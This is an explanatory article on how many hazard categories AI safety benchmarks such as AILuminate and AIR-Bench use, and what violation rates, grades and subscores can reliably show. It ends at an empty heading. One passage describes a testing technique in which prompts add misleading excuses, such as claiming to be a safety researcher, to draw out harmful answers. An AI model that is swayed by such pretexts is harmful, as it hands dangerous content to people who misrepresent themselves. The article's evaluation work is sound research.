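# How finely AI safety benchmarks should divide risk for developers, regulators, buyers and the public

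## Hazard categories, benchmark scores and the people who read them

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI system responds to requests that could lead to harm. Testers send the system a set of prompts, judge each response against written rules and count the failures. They also sort the prompts into categories by subject, such as hate speech or privacy, so that they can report results for each category as well as overall. Benchmarks differ widely in how many categories they use. AILuminate, from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons, has 12. AIR-Bench 2024, which draws its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies, has 314 at its most detailed level.

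If the categories are fine enough, a publisher could report the same test results as one grade, twelve grades or 314 separate rates. The 314 rates would be of little use to a procurement officer with an afternoon to compare two chatbots, but an engineer who wants to know why a chatbot gives out home addresses needs more detail than a single grade provides.

### Hazard, harm and risk

In everyday speech, "hazard", "harm" and "risk" mean nearly the same thing, but safety engineers distinguish between them. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper for version 1.0 of the benchmark, follows the usage of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences.

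The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance, including a near miss, that could plausibly lead to such an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions. Under them, a chatbot producing hateful text may be a hazard, but "hate" itself is not. Benchmark designers use "hazard" more loosely, for kinds of content. A hazard category is a named kind of harmful behaviour or content that a benchmark tests for.

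If a chatbot explains to a tester how to make nerve gas, the explanation is hazardous content. It becomes part of an incident only if someone acts on it and people are harmed, and the risk depends on how likely that is and how many people would be harmed. Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

That limit is easy to forget once the result is a percentage. The usual measure is the violation rate, the share of a system's responses that break the benchmark's rules. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions of this sort. They argue that such a proportion is an observed frequency on chosen prompts and should not pass for a probability of harm. One missing ingredient is how often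 real users make the request, and they propose multiplying a system's rate of failing to refuse by how common the request is in real traffic. With invented numbers: a 2% failure rate on a request that turns up in one conversation in a hundred means one failure in 5,000 conversations. A 10% failure rate on a request that turns up once in 100,000 means one in a million. The category with the worse benchmark score is the rarer problem by a factor of 200. (The sum is rough, since benchmark prompts may be harder or easier than what real users type.)

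Most of the 210 benchmarks also leave out severity. Only 36 distinguish levels of it, and by the reviewers' count 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Narrow categories can partly make up for this by separating serious harms from minor ones. AILuminate's category for nonviolent crimes includes both labour trafficking and vandalism, so readers can't tell from a single rate which of them the system helped with.

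### From prompts to a score

A hazard taxonomy is a benchmark's set of hazard categories, arranged as a flat list or a hierarchy. Its depth is the number of levels it has, which determines how narrow its lowest categories are. A leaf category is one with no categories beneath it. AIR-Bench 2024 has four levels. AILuminate is close to a flat list. It arranges its 12 categories in three groups (physical, nonphysical and contextual) but grades the categories, not the groups.

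The table gives an invented test of 400 prompts, in which only the privacy category has anything beneath it.

| Hazard category | Leaf category | Prompts | Violating responses | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Home addresses | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Privacy | Medical records | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Privacy | Bank details | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| Privacy | Log-in credentials | 25 | 9 | 36% |
| **Privacy, all prompts** | | 100 | 12 | 12% |
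| **Hate** | Hate | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| **Weapons** | Weapons | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| **Whole test** | | 400 | 16 | 4% |

Nine responses about log-in credentials account for most of the problem. They produce a rate of 36% in the most specific category and raise the privacy rate to 12%, but they are hardly noticeable in the overall rate of 4%.

The overall figure also depends on how the tester combines the results. Pooling all 400 responses gives 4%. Averaging the three category rates gives 4.7%, because hate has half the prompts but only a third of the weight. Averaging the six leaf rates gives 8.3%, because four of the six belong to privacy. In AILuminate, pooling and averaging over categories give the same result because every category has 1,000 prompts, but this also means defamation counts for as much as child sexual exploitation. If the designers had split one category in two and given each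 half 1,000 prompts, that subject would have counted double. How a taxonomy divides hazards can therefore affect the total, even for readers who never look at the categories.

Before calculating any scores, MLCommons has a panel of language models mark each response as violating or not, and has people check a small share. It then converts the violation rates into five grades, from Poor to Excellent, mostly by comparison with a reference system. Some benchmarks allow half-marks. The published AIR-Bench scores, for example, include intermediate values.

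The human annotators whose labels MLCommons used to tune the panel had to decide whether a response broke the rules of any category, but not which one. The scoring method assigns every violation to the category of the prompt. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations. In their example, a defamation prompt draws a response that contains no defamation but would help someone commit a nonviolent crime, and that response counts against the system's defamation grade. A hazard grade in AILuminate therefore measures how safely a system responds to prompts about a hazard, which differs slightly from how often it produces that hazard. The difference probably grows as categories narrow, because a violation is then more likely to belong to a different category from the prompt.

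### Three places where depth is chosen

Benchmark designers choose how finely to divide risk when they write the prompts, again when they compute scores, and again when they publish. The phrase "a benchmark with 314 categories" makes these three decisions sound like one.

A benchmark's sampling depth is the narrowest level at which its designers control the number of prompts. MLCommons required its suppliers to spread prompts evenly over the 12 hazard categories and over two kinds of simulated user. The naive user asks outright, while the knowledgeable user adds a misleading excuse, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 for each of its 314 lowest-level categories.

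A benchmark's scores can be coarser than its sampling. Each AILuminate category contains prompts from both kinds of user, but version 1.0 has no separate grade for either, and Ghosh and colleagues mention such grades only as a possible improvement. Scores finer than the sampling are less reliable. AILuminate's definition of nonviolent crimes includes cybercrime, for example, so one could pick out the cybercrime prompts and compute a rate. But the suppliers had no stated quota for those prompts, so the rate would be based on however many they happened to write.

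When Stanford (2024) first released AIR-Bench results on HELM, its public evaluation platform, it published a separate score table for each of the four category levels. The top-level file is 1.3 kilobytes and the level-four file is 119 kilobytes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024*, a database entry, also provides the scores of individual responses from 66 models, which anyone can regroup into their own categories. MLCommons gives developers much less detail. According to its FAQ on version 1.1, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a developer who takes the official test receives a grade report but no log of the prompts that the system failed, because disclosure would compromise a hidden test. The level of detail published can thus depend on test security as well as on what readers want.

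A publisher can merge 314 rates into a dozen, or into one, after the test, but cannot recover 314 dependable rates from a test that sampled only twelve categories. Sampling more categories therefore leaves more options for reporting, but prompts cost money. Spreading AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts over 314 categories would leave about 38 for each instead of 1,000.

Some researchers want readers to choose how much detail they see. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) argue that the common practice of reporting a result as a model, a benchmark name and a score erases the level of detail at which a claim is defensible. Their reporting system places every score on a path through five levels, from a family of related benchmarks down to the scoring rule, so a reader can trace an aggregate claim to its evidence. The system displays the same records in one mode for researchers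 and another for policy readers.

### Who reads the results, and what they decide

If the depth of a taxonomy should depend on its use, its design should start from the decision a reader has to make. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for people who audit AI systems, explicitly takes this approach. Its ten top-level categories set the scope of an audit. An audit of a tool that screens job applicants covers bias and privacy, among other categories, and an audit of a self-driving car adds reliability and security. Below these categories, 21 sub-groups separate areas that need different methods, and 70 subcategories each correspond to a single test protocol. The taxonomy splits a category when assessing it would take two methods, and merges two categories that auditors would always test together.

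Auditors mostly work on behalf of somebody else. Four other audiences have decisions of their own to make.

| Audience | Decision |
|---|---|
| Developers | What to repair |
| Regulators | Whether a system complies with a rule |
| Buyers | Which system fits a particular use |
| The public | Whether to trust a product |

The best direct evidence on how people make such decisions comes from *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with 19 people in the United States working in research, product development and policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. They might reject a model because of a bad score, but they seldom made a decision on a good score alone.

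A drop in one part of the results can lead developers to look for a bug. One interviewee described colleagues asking "why did numbers get worse on this dimension?" and then finding that they had made a mistake. A category rate helps developers narrow the search, but they will usually want the failing prompts themselves to fix the fault. MLCommons lets them see those prompts in its practice test.

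A regulator starts from a legal text, which defines the relevant category and sometimes sets the limit. Relative scores are little help in applying it. A policy researcher told Hardy and colleagues that informing policy requires understanding absolute rather than relative capabilities. Most AILuminate grades are relative. "Good," for example, means that a system gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating responses as the reference system. The reference is likely to improve, so the same grade may later mean a lower violation rate. An official enforcing a fixed limit would need the rate itself, for a category that matches the rule.

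The hazard categories a buyer cares about most depend on the use. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of sexual content, which may be wanted in one application but unacceptable in an application for children. They suggest that users of their standard could leave such a category out, but the official test does not allow this because MLCommons calibrated the scoring to the full set of prompts. A buyer who does not care about sexual content therefore has to ignore the overall grade and read the grades for the other categories.

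Members of the public are usually considering one product and have no means of testing it. Hardy and colleagues did not interview them as a group, so their study does not show what they would do with either twelve grades or a single grade.

Ghosh and colleagues, who designed AILuminate, name three groups of users: model providers, the integrators who build products on those models, and standards bodies and policymakers. The public is not on this list either. Integrators are both buyers and developers, so a single firm may need the same results at two levels of detail. The paper assigns the overall grade to nontechnical users with a yes-or-no question to answer, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. Those are questions for a developer, a buyer and some kind of authority. Hazard grades are for experts and developers.

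MLCommons has not been consistent about whether its benchmark is meant to inform consumers. Its questions and answers for version 1.1 list informing "purchasers and consumers" among the benchmark's aims, but its later benchmark page mentions only purchasers. In its plans for an assurance programme, MLCommons (2026) promises practice and official testing for developers, and a simple risk label based on benchmark results for "decision-makers and non-specialists". It lists corporate governance, procurement and alignment with standards as uses for the label.

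## Statistical limits on reporting fine categories

A violation rate is estimated from a sample of prompts, and the estimate is less precise when the sample is small. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts for each hazard category, while AIR-Bench 2024 has about 18 for each of its finest categories. These sample sizes largely determine what a publisher can responsibly report at each level.

### How many prompts a rate needs

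Suppose a system gives no violating responses in a category. Its true violation rate, meaning the rate over all the prompts of that kind that testers could have written, may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean responses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts and 15% for 18. A system with a perfect score in an 18-prompt AIR-Bench leaf category could therefore still fail on roughly one in seven requests of that kind.

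If the system gives some violating responses, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At an observed rate (p) of 10%, the margin is about 2 percentage points for 1,000 prompts (n) and 14 percentage points for 18 prompts. The table applies both formulas to each level of AIR-Bench, using average category sizes.

| Test and level | Categories | Average prompts per category | Upper bound after no violations | Margin at an observed 10% |
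|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 12 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.9 points |
| AIR-Bench, level 1 | 4 | 1,424 | 0.2% | 1.6 points |
| AIR-Bench, level 2 | 16 | 356 | 0.8% | 3.1 points |
| AIR-Bench, level 3 | 45 | 127 | 2.3% | 5.2 points |
| AIR-Bench, level 4 | 314 | 18 | 15% | 14 points |

The third level, with 45 categories, looks like a reasonable compromise for many purposes. It has nearly four times as many categories as AILuminate, with a margin of error of about five points. Precision drops steeply at the last level, which has 314 categories.

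The margin for 18 prompts is only a rough guide, since it puts the lower end of the range at minus 4%, an impossible rate. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against this kind of interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, because it assumes a large number of independent samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or better-suited frequentist ones. The exact binomial interval, a standard frequentist choice, runs from 1.4% to 35% for two violations in 18 prompts.

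Even that range is probably too narrow for AIR-Bench, because the 18 prompts are not independent. Each leaf has five to ten base prompts, plus two rewordings of each, one in an uncommon dialect and one with an appeal to authority. A leaf with 18 prompts therefore has only six base prompts. If a system always responded alike to all three versions of a request, the leaf would provide only six independent pieces of evidence, and the upper bound after a perfect score would be 39% instead of 15%. The rewordings sometimes change the response, so the actual bound lies between those two figures.

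Solving the problem would take many more prompts. To show with 95% confidence that the true violation rate for a leaf is below 1%, a tester needs 299 independent prompts with no violations. For 314 leaves, that is about 94,000 prompts, more than 16 times the present size of AIR-Bench.

### False alarms across many categories

A long list of categories can also show misleading differences by chance, even if each rate is handled correctly. If a system's true violation rate were 10% in every one of the 314 leaves, and each leaf had 18 independent prompts, about 47 leaves would show no violations and about two would show a rate of one in three or worse. A reader of the full table would mistake these differences for strengths and weaknesses of the system.

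Significance tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a tester checks every leaf for an unusually high rate at the 5% level, about 16 of the 314 will be flagged by chance (314 × 0.05 = 15.7), compared with 0.6 of AILuminate's 12 categories. In the example above, the number would be closer to nine. Violations come in whole numbers, so a test that keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% would flag a leaf with 18 prompts only at five or more violations.

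The tester can allow for the number of tests by setting a stricter significance level. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% by 314, the number of tests. A leaf then needs nine violations in 18 prompts before it counts as unusual. A leaf with a true rate of 30%, three times the rate elsewhere, has a 67% chance of detection under the ordinary test but only 6% under the corrected one. With 12 categories and 1,000 prompts in each, the corrected test would still detect a category with a true rate of 30% virtually every time.

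AIR-Bench reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro was weaker at refusing to make automated decisions about eligibility for education than about other subjects, and that Claude 3 Haiku had a gap on political advertisements. Each finding concerns one system and roughly 18 prompts, and was chosen from nearly 7,000 combinations of 22 systems and the 314 finest categories. Both findings may well be real, but they need a second test. A pattern that recurs across systems is better evidence. Many of the 22 models refused fewer requests for hate speech about occupation than about age. But all the models received the same prompts, so a few mild ones could have produced this pattern.

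A developer can easily follow up such a lead by writing a few hundred more prompts on the subject, so it can tolerate false alarms at leaf level in order to find faults early. A regulator who opened an enforcement case based on one leaf, or a buyer who rejected a product over it, would be making a more serious mistake.

### What an overall grade can hide

Coarse reporting has the opposite weakness. AILuminate gives its top grade, Excellent, to a system with no more than 0.1% violating responses, which allows 12 in 12,000. (The grading table in Ghosh and colleagues includes exactly 0.1%, while their text asks for less than 0.1%. On the stricter wording the limit is 11.)

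The overall grade is a fair description if the 12 violations are scattered, one in each category. But if all 12 fall in child sexual exploitation, the rate there is 1.2%, twelve times the overall rate, and the overall grade is still Excellent. Such a cluster is very unlikely to be chance, because 12 violations falling at random over 12 equal categories would all land in the same one about once in 740 billion times. The exact confidence interval for 12 in 1,000 runs from 0.6% to 2.1%, so even its lower end is six times the overall rate.

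The hazard grade would reveal the problem. If the reference system had a rate of 0.4% in that category, the system under test would get Poor, the lowest grade, for child sexual exploitation, despite its overall grade of Excellent. A hazard grade can also hide a narrower fault, just as the overall grade hides this one.

A benchmark can publish a measure of unevenness beside the total to warn readers without printing every rate. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes Harmony, which measures how evenly a model performs across a benchmark's subdomains. A low value suggests that the average represents the subdomains poorly. The method groups prompts by similarities in the model's own predictions instead of using the designers' categories, so it could in principle detect a weakness that spans several hazard categories. But the groups differ from model to model, so a buyer would have no common categories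 for comparing two products.

### When a subscore deserves reporting

For decades, examination boards have had to decide how finely to divide the results they report. Teachers and pupils want subscores, which are scores on parts of a test reported beside the total, because they seem to show where more work is needed. The main professional rules are in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations have published jointly since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards* page. The 2014 edition's chapter on *Validity* requires anyone who reports more than one score to demonstrate that the separate scores are distinct and reliable. A score is reliable if it would come out much the same on a parallel version of the test, and distinct if it measures something the other scores do not.

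Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, turned these requirements into a calculation. Each test-taker has a true subscore, the average they would get over endless parallel versions of that part of the test. Two simple estimates of it use either the observed subscore or the total score. Haberman's rule is to report the subscore only if it estimates the true subscore better than the total score does.

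The measure of quality is the proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error of the estimate ÷ variance of the true subscores)

Proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is 0 for an estimate no better than assuming that everyone is average, and 1 for a perfect estimate. The PRMSE of an observed subscore equals the subscore's reliability, while the PRMSE of the total score depends on how closely the total correlates with the true subscore.

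*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the rule to a test for prospective primary school teachers that has 30 questions on each of four subjects.

| Subject | PRMSE from the subscore | PRMSE from the total | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
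| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

A candidate's score on all 120 questions is a better guide to their knowledge of science than their score on the 30 science questions alone, because the total includes many more questions and people who do well in one subject tend to do well in the others.

Sinharay and colleagues then show how much shorter subscores can vary between forms of a test. They divided the mathematics and science questions into three roughly parallel forms, each with ten questions per subject. On the first form, 6,035 candidates scored in the bottom quarter in science and would probably have received extra teaching. On the second form, 34% of them scored above that level, and on the third, 49% did. Of 373 candidates who looked strong in science and weak in mathematics on the first form, only about half did better in science than in mathematics on either of the other forms.

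Those subscores had ten questions each. An average AIR-Bench leaf has 18 prompts, made from about six base prompts. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied Haberman's rule to 25 operational tests and found that 16 of them had no subscore worth reporting. His simulations suggest that a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85, after correcting for measurement error. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest*, a Cambridge Assessment paper, found 16 of 94 subtests useful.

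Correcting for measurement error can greatly raise the correlation between two scores. *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* (2017) describes a statistics exam at a Dutch university where scores on the multiple-choice and open questions correlated at 0.63, which the article treats as modest enough for the two parts to count as distinct. Neither subscore passed Haberman's test. Their reliabilities were only 0.66 and 0.63, and dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities gives 0.98. Apart from noise, the two parts ranked students almost identically. Two leaf categories in a safety benchmark could likewise look distinct because their rates are noisy, even if they measure the same thing.

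To carry the rule over to AI benchmarks, one treats systems as the test-takers. Reliability then depends on how much the systems differ as well as on the number of prompts:

reliability = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + sampling variance)

Average refusal rates in the first AIR-Bench study ranged from 15% to 89% across 22 models. Suppose that true violation rates in a leaf average 50%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Eighteen independent prompts then give a reliability of 0.86, which is good enough to separate cautious models from permissive ones. A buyer is more likely to be choosing among leading systems with similar, low violation rates. If these average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability falls to 0.34, and the same leaf may be useless for choosing among them. With 1,000 prompts, reliability would be 0.97.

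Hazard categories reported separately must be distinct as well as reliably scored. Factor analyses can examine whether they are distinct by looking at how the scores of real systems vary together, but the small number of systems is a limitation. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method relies on estimates from sample data and ignores their sampling variability, which matters more with a few dozen AI systems than with several thousand trainee teachers.

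One reason not to apply the rule mechanically to safety is that it is based on a subscore's average accuracy over all test-takers. The total may predict a category well for most systems but badly for one with an unusual gap. The module on subscores gives the example of an imaginary candidate with an almost average total of 75 but only 12 out of 30 in mathematics. Her true mathematics score is estimated at 18.3 from her total and 13.1 from her subscore. For a hazard such as nerve gas, a regulator most needs to know about the system that departs from the pattern, so the case for a separate score is strong, but that score must still be based on enough prompts.

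Test designers have two main remedies for a weak subscore. They can merge it with a neighbour, as in the module's suggestion of combining "Physics: theory" with "Physics: applications", or report a weighted estimate that draws on other results. In the example of similar systems, a leaf rate of 28% would shrink towards the average of 10% in proportion to its reliability, giving 10 + 0.34 × (28 − 10) = 16%. Such estimates are usually more accurate, and developers could use them to rank faults for investigation, but they are awkward for anyone else. Sinharay and colleagues concede that the public may dislike a reading score that depends partly on writing, and a company could reasonably object if its official privacy rate depended on how other companies' systems behaved.

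### Errors in judging and sorting responses

The calculations so far assume that every response is judged correctly. Ghosh and colleagues describe mistakes by the panel of language models that judges responses for AILuminate as the greatest source of error they have observed. They designed the panel to miss as few violations as possible, so it marks many acceptable responses as violations. The resulting error band can span several grades, and it widens as a system's results get worse.

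More prompts do not reduce this error. If the panel wrongly marked a hypothetical 2% of acceptable responses as violations, a flawless system would show about 20 violations in each AILuminate category and 240 overall, far above the limit for Excellent. The same error rate would produce at least one false violation in about 96 of AIR-Bench's 314 leaf categories, and a reader could mistake these for 96 small defects in the system.

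Most AILuminate grades compare a system with a reference that the same panel has judged. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this substantially reduces the effect on grades, since the panel's bias applies to both. The comparison does prevent the bias from lowering grades across the board, but systems still look more alike than they are. Suppose the panel also misses 5% of real violations, and the reference has a true violation rate of 1%. A system with a true rate of 0.5% should get Very Good, the grade for half the reference's rate or less. The panel would record 2.5% for the system and 2.9% for the reference, a ratio of 0.84, so the system would get only Good. A system with a true rate of 3% should get Poor but would get Fair.

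Narrow categories can make judging easier. AIR-Bench uses GPT-4o as its judge, with separate instructions for each of its 314 leaf categories. It reports a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86 between the judge and human annotators, compared with 0.69 reported for a single set of instructions covering all categories. But the 0.86 covers all the leaves together, so it could hide poor judging in any one of them. A language model drafted most of the instructions, and a badly written set would affect only its own leaf, where the result would look like a fault in the system under test.

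AILuminate files every violation under the category of the prompt, which can misstate the rates for individual categories. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses to defamation prompts are violating, but 12 of these contain no defamation and instead help with a crime. The reported defamation rate is 2%, although the system defamed someone in only 0.8% of responses. The overall rate is unaffected, because each violating response counts once, whatever its category. Some responses belong in two categories. Ghosh and colleagues mention one that endorses violence against a racial group and so falls under both hate and violent crimes.

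Merging categories corrects some of these errors. If a prompt about bank details draws out a home address, the violation is counted in the wrong subcategory but the right parent category, privacy. A regulator whose rule concerns the content of responses should therefore be more cautious about rates for subcategories than for parent categories, unless the tester has classified the responses directly. Ghosh and colleagues list classifying responses as a possible improvement to AILuminate.

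Yu and colleagues describe a related problem with labels based on subject matter. In one study they cite, prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" fell into different clusters, such as operational planning and narrative role-play. Splitting that category by type of violence would leave planning and role-play mixed in every subcategory. Finer categories help a developer only if they separate prompts on which systems fail differently.

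### Weighting categories by expected use

Buyers have a reason to want category rates even if the overall rate is accurate. A benchmark's total reflects the mix of prompts that its designers chose, and a buyer's customers will send a different mix. The adjustment for real traffic that Yu and colleagues propose can allow for this:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × in-the-wild prevalence

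The paper illustrates the formula with AIR-Bench refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and prevalences from WildChat, a dataset of about a million real user queries. Two of the four results in its main table do not follow from the inputs beside them. The table below repeats the calculation, with prevalences and results per 100,000 queries.

| Category | Refusal rate as printed | Prevalence | Result as printed | Result from the printed inputs | Result from the appendix's refusal rates |
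|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 50 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 140 | 7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 790 | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 5,930 | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

The paper's appendix instead gives refusal rates of 0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content, and the products are correct with those values. The main table has evidently swapped both the refusal rates and the results for the two categories. The main text names violence and extremism as the large exposure, but the corrected figures show that it is sexual content, at about one query in 87. Self-harm comes to about one in 91,000. The general argument still holds, since categories with refusal rates between 0.8 and 0.98 can differ a thousandfold in expected frequency.

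The individual figures are less reliable than they look. A failure rate of 2.2% on self-harm could be two failures in 90 prompts, which gives an exact confidence interval of 0.3% to 7.8%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge sampling bias in WildChat and present the exercise as a demonstration that prevalence matters, not as a precise estimate of risk.

A buyer can replace the public prevalences with its own. Suppose two systems have the same overall violation rate on a test with equal numbers of privacy and sexual prompts. System A fails on 1% of the privacy prompts and 3% of the sexual ones, and System B has the two rates reversed. At a bank, one conversation in 100 might involve private data and one in 10,000 might involve sex. System A would then produce about 103 failures per million conversations and System B about 301. On a companionship app where five conversations in 100 are sexual and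 one in 1,000 involves private data, System A would produce about 1,510 failures per million and System B about 530. System A is therefore better for the bank and System B for the app, even though their overall rates are the same. Grades for each category would show where each system is weaker, but the buyer needs the underlying rates to estimate the number of failures.

Small categories are less of a problem when a buyer weights their rates by its own traffic than when it reads each rate separately. If the traffic is spread over hundreds of narrow categories, the random errors in their rates largely cancel in the weighted total. If 80% of the relevant traffic falls in one category with 18 prompts and an observed rate of 10%, that category contributes a margin of error of about 11 percentage points to the total. The buyer should then commission more prompts for that category. Prevalence is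 also harder to estimate for narrow categories because each has fewer real requests to count.

Designers could instead choose prompts in proportion to real traffic, one option Yu and colleagues suggest. The total would be easier to interpret, but rare hazards would get very few prompts. If 12,000 prompts followed the prevalences of the four categories above, sexual content would get about 10,300 and self-harm 87. Using equal numbers of prompts per category and weighting the results afterwards keeps the rare categories measurable and lets each buyer apply its own weights.

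The frequency of failures still doesn't measure their severity, and a buyer may care more about one failure on self-harm than a thousand on sexual content. Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to expected liability for one narrow category, copyright. They start from a 0.6% failure rate for GPT-4 Turbo and assume a platform with about 3.65 million queries a year, of which about 1% are relevant hostile requests. They also assume that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action and that a typical award is $31,591. The expected liability is then about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. Awards two standard deviations below or above the typical figure, on a logarithmic scale, would change it to about $150 or $1.3 million. For this buyer, a more precise failure rate would do little to narrow that range.

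## What model scores show about coarse and fine categories

Public benchmark results show that an overall score usually puts AI models in roughly the right order but gives little idea of where a particular model fails. If models differed only in how cautious they were, one score would describe each of them and category rates would add only noise. Some of the clearest differences between models also lie outside the hazards that benchmark designers list.

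### Four group scores behind one average

AIR-Bench 2024 has four top-level groups. In *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists eight models' scores in each group from Stanford's October 2025 release. A score of 1 is the safest possible result. Developers have since replaced these models, but the pattern in the scores is still useful.

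| Model | Overall | System and operational | Content safety | Societal | Legal and rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
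| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

The overall score sorts the models into tiers well. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the top two in every group, and the same three models are always the bottom three. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, ranges from 0.90 to 0.99 between the overall score and each group score. A buyer who only wanted to avoid the weakest models could have used the overall score alone.

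Choosing between the top two models is harder. GPT-5's three-point overall lead comes entirely from system and operational risks, which include security attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on content safety and slightly better on societal risks, and the two tied on legal and rights-related risks. The overall scores match an equally weighted average of the four risk groups. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would come first if system and operational risks had less than about an eighth of the weight and the other three groups shared the rest equally.

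Each group contains hundreds of prompts, so a 17-point gap is much stronger evidence than the gaps in single leaf categories that the first AIR-Bench study reported. From four numbers alone, a company building a homework helper might reasonably have preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5, and one worried about cyberattacks might have preferred GPT-5.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, would have needed the lower levels of the taxonomy to tell whether the failures behind Claude's score of 0.81 were spread across the group or concentrated in a few subjects.

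Stanford AIMS Lab lists AIR-Bench as saturated, meaning the best models have little room left to improve on it. That description fits GPT-5's overall score better than its 0.83 on content safety.

An average can also make a large difference on one test look small when models score near the maximum on most of the others. HELM Safety, a separate Stanford suite, averages five tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives averages from the October 2025 release of 0.84 for Grok-4 and 0.98 for GPT-5. On HarmBench, a set of 400 prompts that try to draw out harmful behaviour, Grok-4 scored 0.40 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. All six models with results scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests. HarmBench therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the two averages. A reader who saw only Grok-4's average of 0.84 would have no reason to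 suspect a score as low as 0.40.

### Ranking models with six prompts

If order is all that matters, testers need surprisingly few prompts. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, analysed the results of 82 models on AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts. Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. It treats each model as a test-taker, each prompt as a question and each safe response as a correct answer:

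P(safe response) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, its general tendency to respond safely. The prompt's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a safe response has a 50% chance. The prompt's discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance changes with ability. If a is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty responds safely 88% of the time and a model one unit below does so 12%. If a is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the prompt is much less useful for telling the two models apart.

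The formula leads to a measure of how much a prompt contributes to the estimate of a model's ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

A prompt is most informative when the model has an even chance of responding safely. At that point, a prompt with a discrimination of 2 gives 16 times as much information as one with 0.5. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, sends the most informative prompt for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats.

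Spagliardi and colleagues set ten models aside, estimated the prompts' parameters from the others and ranked the ten with an adaptive test. They repeated this with many random splits of the models. On AIR-Bench, six adaptively chosen prompts per model gave an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the full test. Six random prompts gave about 0.73, and 38 gave 0.93.

Six prompts can cover at most six of the 314 leaf categories, yet the test still puts the models in nearly the right order, so a rough league table does not need a deep taxonomy. But a correlation of 0.91 leaves room for many small ranking errors. In a list of ten models, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on down to the last pair would still give 0.94. The adaptive test can separate strong models from weak ones, but a buyer should not rely on it to choose between two models ranked next to each other.

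Such a test is also unsuitable for finding unusual faults, because it favours prompts on which models differ and neglects those that almost every model handles safely. If a new model alone gave detailed help with one of those neglected requests, its developer would want to know, but the short test would probably never send the prompt. The result also depends on treating safety as a single ability. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be one, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

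### Three factors behind eight benchmarks

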